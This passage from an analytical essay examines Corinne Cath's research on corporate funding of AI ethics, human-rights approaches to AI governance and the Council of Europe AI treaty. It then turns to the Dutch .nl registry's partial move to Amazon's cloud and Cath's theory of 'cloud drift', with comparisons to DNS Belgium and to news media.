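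Cath concludes that companies seldom need to dictate findings, because they can choose whom to fund. They prefer researchers who want to improve AI systems within existing arrangements, for example through ethical codes or fairness measures, over those who question the arrangements. Funding makes the first group more prominent, and junior researchers learn which questions lead to a career.

Keyes had more freedom. In 2019 Keyes won a Microsoft fellowship that paid three years of tuition and salary, and the company did not interfere in the research. Keyes then testified to the Washington state legislature in favour of regulating facial recognition, and Microsoft argued the other side. The company argued in part that it could deal with bias itself by involving experts from marginalised communities, or, as Keyes puts it, "people like me". Keyes also noticed that time spent with new colleagues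 at Microsoft weakened ties with the communities that had motivated the work.

These stories are persuasive about how influence can work without censorship, but not about how common it is. Cath and Keyes say they synthesised them from their experiences, and Cath does not name the companies in her account. The senior researchers may also have kept quiet about the business model because they thought the advice was useless, which is a different failing from deference to a funder. Separating the two would require comparing funded and unfunded work on the same questions. Keyes's testimony is evidence that a funded critic can still oppose the funder in public.

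Cath and Keyes reject simple refusal of company money as general advice, because funding for AI ethics outside the large companies is so precarious that few researchers can afford to refuse. Accepting the money is also riskier for junior academics, who can survive the damage to their reputation less easily than senior ones. Taking the money and criticising the company anyway works once or twice, until funders notice. Cath and Keyes favour what the political theorist Bonnie Honig calls "feminist refusal", which in their version means treating both acceptance and refusal as temporary tactics and reviewing the choice with trusted colleagues. For instance, a researcher might accept a grant and make the limits of what the company will change part of the study. This approach acknowledges the difficulty but gives little guidance on when to stop. Their disclosure at the end fits the argument, since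 nobody funded Cath's contribution and Keyes was still on the Microsoft fellowship.

They also ask governments and foundations to pay for critical research, and warn against assuming that a non-profit organisation benefits a community. Phan and colleagues cite Lily Hu's related argument that advocacy groups gain resources and standing from industry partnerships, while companies use the partnerships to deflect political demands. This argument also applies to human rights groups.

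### Objections to the human rights approach

Some legal scholars doubt that human rights law suits AI at all. Hin-Yan Liu called it too "brittle" in 2021. *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations of the Human Rights Legal Framework* (2022) attributes the mismatch to how noticeable AI harms are, when they occur and what causes them. The paper quotes the disability rights activist Mia Ahlgren on a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects in the first round. The applicant may never learn that an algorithm made the decision or that disability played a part, and so has nothing to take to court.

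Defenders can answer that impact assessments do not depend on a victim coming forward, but Gray warns that the experts who carry them out may give more weight to short-term harms they can calculate than to diffuse ones. *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, 2022), which names the 2020 tutorial among its inspirations, makes the more modest argument that respect for human rights is necessary for ethical AI but not sufficient, because rights protect a set of especially important claims and leave other concerns to other frameworks. This seems right. The objection is much weaker for police facial recognition, where there is an identifiable camera, operator and crowd, than for many small disadvantages in hiring or pricing.

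Human rights law also binds states more firmly than companies. States are expected to regulate companies and provide remedies against them, but this works badly when the state is the abuser. Su gives the example of SenseNets, a company whose facial recognition products were part of the surveillance of Uighurs in Xinjiang, and finds no clear legal remedy beyond mobilising public opinion. Even where courts are strong, the victories Su describes were against public bodies. After the tutorial, Latonero came to a similar view about companies, concluding with Agarwal in *Human Rights Impact Assessments* (2021), a study of Facebook's failure in Myanmar, that mandatory measures may be needed alongside voluntary ones.

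Gray worries most that human rights will become another expert language, in which lawyers and professional activists speak for everyone else. The tutorial was itself for scholars, advocates and machine learning practitioners, and RFC 8280 had similarly translated rights into questions for engineers. Gray still wants to keep human rights because people can use them to challenge authority, including a state's authority to use biometric surveillance in the first place. Prabhakaran and colleagues add that indigenous movements and Arab Spring protesters have claimed these rights without waiting for experts. Neither reply helps much with impact assessments, which someone with training still has to write.

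### Rights-based AI governance in 2026

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the most direct attempt to give the approach legal force. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU. According to CAIDP's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), the convention is the first legally binding international treaty of its kind and covers AI systems from design to decommissioning. Irish Tech News reported that the first signatories, in September 2024, included the EU, the UK, the US and Israel.

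Ratification has been slower. The European Parliament gave its consent by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, 2026), and the EU ratified on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five. In mid-June the Dutch Treaty Database still listed no date for the convention to enter into force for the EU.

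Many advocates were disappointed with the text. In *Why human rights must be at the core of AI governance* (2024), the digital rights organisation Access Now criticised its broad exemptions for national security and defence, and industry lobbying to weaken the obligations. Access Now also criticised the EU's AI Act for exempting law enforcement and migration authorities from transparency requirements. The police in the tutorial's example are therefore among the users that binding law treats most leniently.

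Cath's question about who sets the agenda also applies to the human rights institutions. In October 2026 the Council of Europe, which describes its purpose as promoting human rights, democracy and the rule of law, signed a cooperation agreement on AI with Microsoft, as Daws (2026) reported in *Council of Europe and Microsoft sign AI cooperation agreement*. The partnership may give the Council useful access to a company whose conduct it wants to influence, but it also gives Microsoft closer ties to the treaty's sponsor than most civil society groups have.

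Access Now also argued that organisations concerned with AI safety and existential risk distract the public from present harms, and dismissed some of the risks as science fiction that will never materialise. Access Now offers no argument for this prediction. It should not be attributed to Cath, who takes no position on existential risk in the 2018 introduction, the tutorial description or the chapter with Keyes.

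## Big Tech's clouds and the .nl registry's move to Amazon

Cloud computing means renting computers instead of owning them. Customers store data and run programs in the provider's data centres, pay for what they use and can add capacity within minutes. The very large providers, known as hyperscalers, also offer ready-made databases, login systems and other services, which save customers work but can make it harder to leave. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together hold two thirds of the global market, according to *Clouded judgments* (Ferrari Braun and Cath, 2026).

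After the doctorate on the IETF, Cath began to study how these companies affect the other organisations that keep the internet running. Cath edited *Eaten by the Internet* (2023), a collection with chapters on satellites, privacy and online advertising, and an interview with Meredith Whittaker of the messaging app Signal. Cath has argued, in the book and since, that control of infrastructure is a form of political power. A company that runs the machines other organisations depend on can raise its prices or withdraw a service, and its customers have to adapt. Cath has most closely studied the case of the Dutch foundation that runs the .nl registry.

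### What the .nl registry does

The domain name system (DNS) translates the names people use, such as politie.nl for the Dutch police, into the numbers computers use to find each other. When somebody types in politie.nl, their computer queries the servers for .nl to find out which machines hold that name's records, then queries those machines for the number. The Stichting Internet Domeinregistratie Nederland (SIDN), a private non-profit foundation, is the registry for .nl, which has over six million names.

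SIDN runs two connected systems. Companies that sell domain names use the registration system to add, change and cancel them. SIDN uses that system's database to make the zone file, a list of all .nl names and the servers responsible for each. It signs the file cryptographically and publishes it on the second system, a set of name servers around the world. Existing websites stay reachable if the registration system fails, but nobody can register a name or correct an entry. If the name servers fail, .nl websites and email stop working.

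### SIDN's plan and the first objections

SIDN announced on 29 January 2024 that it would move part of its systems to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. SIDN gave its first reasons in *We want to continue pioneering*: looking after equipment in two data centres took a lot of time, and running its own servers gave it no real advantage. The announcement also forecast that the whole sector would move to the cloud within five to eight years.

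The news caused an outcry, partly because people thought SIDN was moving more than it was. DutchNews.nl's *Criticism as Dutch domain registry plans move to Amazon cloud* (2024) described a transfer of the .nl domain and SIDN's "complete ICT services". SIDN later admitted that it had explained the plan badly. SIDN's *Why the AWS public cloud is our preferred option* clarified that only the registration system would move, to data centres in Frankfurt and Dublin, and that SIDN alone would hold the encryption keys. All .nl websites would keep working even if AWS failed worldwide.

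Cath and Hubert (2024) argued against the move in *The Dangers of Moving Key Internet Governance Functions to Amazon’s Cloud*. Bert Hubert, the founder of the DNS software company PowerDNS, had also worked for the Dutch government on national security. They doubted SIDN's claim that no European company could do the job, since the French and German registries managed larger countries' domains independently. They expected that SIDN would be a minor customer at Amazon's helpdesk in a crisis. They also expected it to lose the ability to rebuild its own services, writing that "to be good with technology requires actually doing technology".

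Cath and Hubert also warned that a disruption at AWS would disrupt the internet in the Netherlands and cut off communication from abroad. The warning was overstated if SIDN kept the name servers elsewhere, as it said it would. Their worry about lost skills doesn't depend on that scenario, and it became the focus of Cath's later research.

The government had limited power to intervene. It had a non-binding covenant with SIDN, under which SIDN had to consult the internet community and keep a connection to the Netherlands. Cath and Hubert argued that SIDN had broken the trust the covenant relied on.

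### Approval with conditions

SIDN agreed to take no irreversible steps while the government investigated. In January 2025 the government approved a smaller migration. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs gave the reasons in a letter to parliament, *Besluit SIDN migratie .nl domeinregistratiesysteem naar AWS* (2025).

The consultancy KPMG had compared eight Dutch and European providers with the three hyperscalers. It found that the eight could only partly meet SIDN's requirements, while the hyperscalers could meet them all. SIDN took this to confirm that its decision had been "considered and rational". But KPMG was not asked to judge the requirements, and its researchers did not verify the public information and interviews they relied on.

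The intelligence service, the AIVD, was more worried. It treated the registration system as part of the DNS chain and found national security risks in handing any of that chain exclusively to companies outside the Netherlands. It advised keeping everything with a Dutch company on Dutch soil. If no Dutch solution existed, a limited part of the registration system could go abroad with extra safeguards. Nobody had asked the AIVD about the risks of leaving the system on SIDN's own ageing equipment, so one could not tell from its advice which option was more dangerous.

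SIDN accepted the conditions. A Dutch provider would host the database behind the zone file, and SIDN would generate, sign and publish the file without using AWS. With these safeguards, trouble at Amazon could block new registrations but should not take .nl offline. SIDN still had no exit strategy, but the government let it continue working on the migration while it wrote one.

### What parliament did, and where the move stands

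By March 2025 Donald Trump was back in office, and Dutch MPs had become more nervous about depending on American companies. In a debate reported by NL Times, Barbara Kathmann of GroenLinks-PvdA called the .nl domain "a kind of tricolor" and argued for keeping the whole system in the Netherlands. Jan Valize of the PVV, the minister's party, replied that the decision to outsource had been well considered.

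Accounts of the result differ. Cath (2025), in *Clouds Over Public Infrastructure*, wrote that parliament voted unanimously to halt the migration, at least temporarily, and demanded new consultations. SIDN's *Constructive talks with Dutch cloud service providers* describes a motion asking the government to explore how the part going to AWS could eventually return to a Dutch provider. In SIDN's account, the move was still going ahead. "Halt" overstates what followed, because a motion does not bind a Dutch government and SIDN continued to prepare.

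Sixteen cloud companies came to a meeting in May 2025. Twelve then registered an interest, and SIDN continued talking to three. SIDN's *Update on discussions with 3 Dutch cloud service providers* reported that none of the three could yet fully meet its requirements. SIDN planned to open its new registration platform, Hello Registry, on 1 September 2026 but postponed it to 3 November, according to Realtime Register's *SIDN Announces New Hello Registry Migration Date*. Cath's *The Internet's Resilience and the Cloud*, a set of slides for a July 2026 IETF meeting in Vienna, described the situation as "partial migration, partial EU solutions".

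The campaign therefore changed the plan without stopping it. Cath and Hubert had allies with different motives. The Dutch branch of the Internet Society wrote an open letter about sovereignty and privacy, which the research institute Waag Futurelab supported. The Dutch IT magazine Computable reported that the trade association for Dutch cloud companies had complained about SIDN not holding an open tender. The association's members stood to gain from one. SIDN's head of security, Ferry Stelte, prefers to see the outcome as a refinement of the original plan, according to Computable's conference advertorial *Hoe SIDN ondanks politieke druk toch naar AWS gaat* (2026).

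Cath writes that the controversy also led the government to pause its own move to Microsoft's cloud. The controversy may have contributed, but Trump's return gave MPs a reason to worry about both moves. According to DutchNews.nl's *Government turns to German cloud provider to cut US reliance* (2026), Google, Microsoft and Amazon still hosted most government systems in April 2026, when the government signed its first agreement with a European provider, the German company StackIT.

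### Cloud drift

Most of the Dutch debate was about where the data would be and which country's law would apply. Cath thought this missed a deeper problem, and first developed the point in *Clouds Over the Netherlands* (2025), a report for the critical infrastructure lab at the University of Amsterdam. The journal article *Cloud drift* (Cath, 2026) then used documents and 13 interviews to study how moving to a hyperscaler changes an institution. Registries have authority largely because they run their own systems well. According to Cath, they put that authority at risk when the move changes their staff, systems and purpose.

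When an institution moves to one company's cloud, skills specific to that cloud replace its staff's knowledge of the institution's own work. Cath reported in 2025 that SIDN had already begun to hire AWS specialists over people with broader technical skills, and to put more effort into managing suppliers. ARTICLE 19's *Netherlands*, a summary of the article, describes long-serving engineers who could "just pick up the phone" to colleagues at other networks when something broke. Those contacts disappear as the engineers leave or lose influence.

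SIDN expected the opposite, arguing that maintaining ordinary servers burdened its staff and that outsourcing this work would free them to improve the DNS and the security of .nl. Cath and SIDN disagree about whether routine maintenance distracts engineers from their specialist work or builds their expertise. That probably depends on the task. Replacing failed disks teaches little about domain names, but an engineer who has never restored the registration system may not know how to do it in an emergency.

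The registry gives up control of its "production environment", the live computers that run its service. The hyperscaler then makes the basic decisions about computing, prices and which services remain available. SIDN responded by using open-source software and open standards, so that it could move the system elsewhere, and by reviewing every six months which AWS services it used. This should make leaving easier, but SIDN would still need staff who could run the system outside AWS.

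Cath argues that local public stewards turn into software companies seeking scale. SIDN was working with CIRA, the Canadian registry, on registration software that it intended to sell as a subscription service. Cath finds that SIDN began to put growth ahead of resilience and judge itself more by market performance than by how well it served the public. SIDN denied any commercial motive for using the cloud and said the work with CIRA was entirely separate. The denial is not fully convincing, because the original announcement mentioned making it easier to bring new services to market.

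The evidence about purpose is also the hardest to fit into the theory. In 2024 Cath and Hubert suggested that SIDN had chosen Amazon partly because it wanted to sell software worldwide. If so, commercial ambition led SIDN to the cloud, whereas in cloud drift the move to the cloud is supposed to produce the ambition. SIDN had ordinary reasons to look for income, since .nl had stopped growing and the cost of complying with regulation was rising. The two processes could reinforce each other, but they are hard to separate in a study of one registry.

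### Why planning can be enough

Cath argues that even preparing for a move, or moving only in part, can change an institution. A registry that expects to be on AWS in two years will hire people who know AWS, design its new software for the cloud and put off investing in its own data centres. If parliament then objects, staying put will cost more than it did when the registry decided to move, and the cloud will look inevitable partly because the registry has stopped preparing for anything else.

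This is the most useful idea in the article, because it explains why SIDN's promise to take no irreversible steps may have protected less than it seemed to. SIDN could keep that promise by leaving its servers where they were, even as its staff and plans changed. Regulators who want to keep the choice open would have to look at hiring and maintenance budgets as well as contracts.

It is also difficult to prove. An institution short of engineers may choose the cloud because it has already lost the skills to manage without it, and an observer would see much the same pattern. It would help to compare registries that had similar staff and equipment but never planned a move.

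Cath also had a stake in the case, having publicly opposed the move within two weeks of the announcement. The academic analysis followed two years later. As with the IETF, being involved probably gave Cath a better understanding of the dispute, but critics of SIDN may also have been readier to talk to a fellow critic. The evidence is strongest on what changed while SIDN prepared for the move. The article came out in May 2026, before the new platform was due to open, so claims about what would happen after the move were still largely predictions. Cath's 2025 essay was careful to describe several of the changes as risks. The Vienna slides are less careful, with a line about "SIDN nerds" giving way to "AWS bots".

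### Would a European cloud solve the problem?

Digital sovereignty usually means that a country or the EU can run its essential technology without depending on foreign companies or governments. The best-known European plan is EuroStack, which the technology policy expert Francesca Bria and colleagues published in February 2025. They estimated that Europe imports over 80% of its digital products and services. They proposed European alternatives at every level from chips to AI applications, with a €10 billion fund and a preference for European products in public purchasing. In March, 70 companies, including Airbus and the French cloud provider OVHcloud, urged the European Commission to act and warned that Europe's dependence on foreign technology would be irreversible within three years.

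The argument for sovereignty is strong where the danger is a foreign government. An American president or court can pressure an American company wherever its data centres are. SIDN itself warned about dependence on US infrastructure in November 2026, after a Texas court had a .com domain switched off worldwide, according to Domain Brief's *DNS Belgium verlegt die Registrierung von .be von AWS zu Scaleway*. Moving to a European company reduces that risk.

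Cath does not deny the risk, but argues that cloud drift happens regardless of who owns the cloud or where it is. A French or Dutch provider also needs to make a profit, sets its own prices and replaces its customers' engineers with its own. Cath also traces the language of sovereignty to nationalist and military thinking, and says the companies calling for "Buy European" rules want to keep the current economic model in a more "homegrown" form. Cath thinks it is better to ask whether society needs so much computing and who gains from it.

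Cath is persuasive that replacing Amazon with a European company would not bring back SIDN's engineers, but her argument treats commercial providers as more alike than they are. A registry that rents basic servers from a small company can leave more easily than one that builds its system around a hyperscaler's own services, and it is a more important customer to its provider. Asking how much computing society needs also does little to help a registry with old servers and a modest workload. Cath and Hubert's original advice, to keep doing the work in-house as other registries do, was more practical.

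Hubert regards the local alternatives, the small "sovereign" clouds now on offer in the Netherlands, as little more than window dressing, according to Computer Weekly's *Dutch cloud pioneers face the hard limits of digital sovereignty*.

### The Belgian comparison

DNS Belgium, the registry for .be, had run its registration system on AWS since 2017. In December 2025 it announced it would leave, and a year later it chose the French provider Scaleway, as reported in CircleID's *DNS Belgium Chooses Scaleway Over AWS to Reduce Reliance on US Technology*. It will move the smaller domains .brussels and .vlaanderen in the first half of 2027, then .be at a date it has not yet set. Some non-critical work will stay on AWS.

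ARTICLE 19 cites the Belgian decision as proof that "cloud drift is not destiny". The case supports that claim, but it also counts against the stronger version of Cath's theory, that moving to the cloud can permanently erode an institution's independence. After more than eight years on AWS, DNS Belgium could still plan its own departure. In May 2026 it replaced its Oracle database with an open-source one, partly because Oracle's licensing terms were a problem outside the big American clouds. It will also keep running its registration platforms itself.

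However, DNS Belgium is leaving for geopolitical reasons, not because it wants to run its own servers again. By Cath's reasoning, it is replacing one commercial cloud with another, and the pressures on staff and purpose remain. It would help to know whether DNS Belgium's staff and priorities changed after 2017 in the way Cath describes.

The decision is awkward for SIDN too, because Scaleway was one of the eight companies in KPMG's 2024 comparison that could only partly meet SIDN's requirements. Either Scaleway has improved since then or the Belgians required less. If they required less, SIDN may have asked for more than a registry needs. RIPE NCC, which distributes internet addresses in Europe and the Middle East, also began rebuilding its systems in 2026 to rely less on American hyperscalers, according to Dutch IT Channel's *RIPE NCC neemt afscheid van Amerikaanse cloud-hyperscalers*.

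### News media, outages and AI

Cath expects the same pattern at universities, media organisations, governments and civil society groups. Ferrari Braun and Cath studied European news companies, most of which have moved to hyperscaler clouds over the past decade and now rely on the hyperscalers to provide and maintain their infrastructure. Earlier research looked mainly at how platforms such as Facebook affect news distribution. The cloud affects more of a publisher's business, because journalists may need it to write and publish a story.

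On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia took down Signal, banks, games and many other services for hours. Two automated processes had interfered with each other and left an empty DNS record for one of Amazon's main databases, so other programs could not find it. Speaking for ARTICLE 19, Cath called such disruptions failures of democracy as well as technology, because news sites and secure messaging can go down together. The outage is good evidence that many services depend on one company, but weaker evidence that organisations would be safer on their own servers, which also fail, though usually at different times.

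AI makes the concentration harder to undo. Even leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rely on the hyperscalers for much of their computing power, and the hyperscalers also invest in AI developers and sell their own AI services. A ministry that adopts an AI system may therefore become more dependent on the company that already stores its files.

The European Commission's main response has been to plan more capacity. In April 2025 it announced a Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to at least triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. Cath took the other side in an essay that month, praising a statement from the Paris AI Action Summit in which more than 130 organisations asked for computing to stay within planetary limits, and arguing that their appeal deserved at least as much attention as the one from 70 industry leaders. ARTICLE 19 is concerned that access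 to information increasingly depends on the "products, prices, and policies" of three companies. More European data centres could weaken those companies' hold on the market, but only if publishers, ministries and AI developers move to them, and Cath would still want to know what the extra computing is for.
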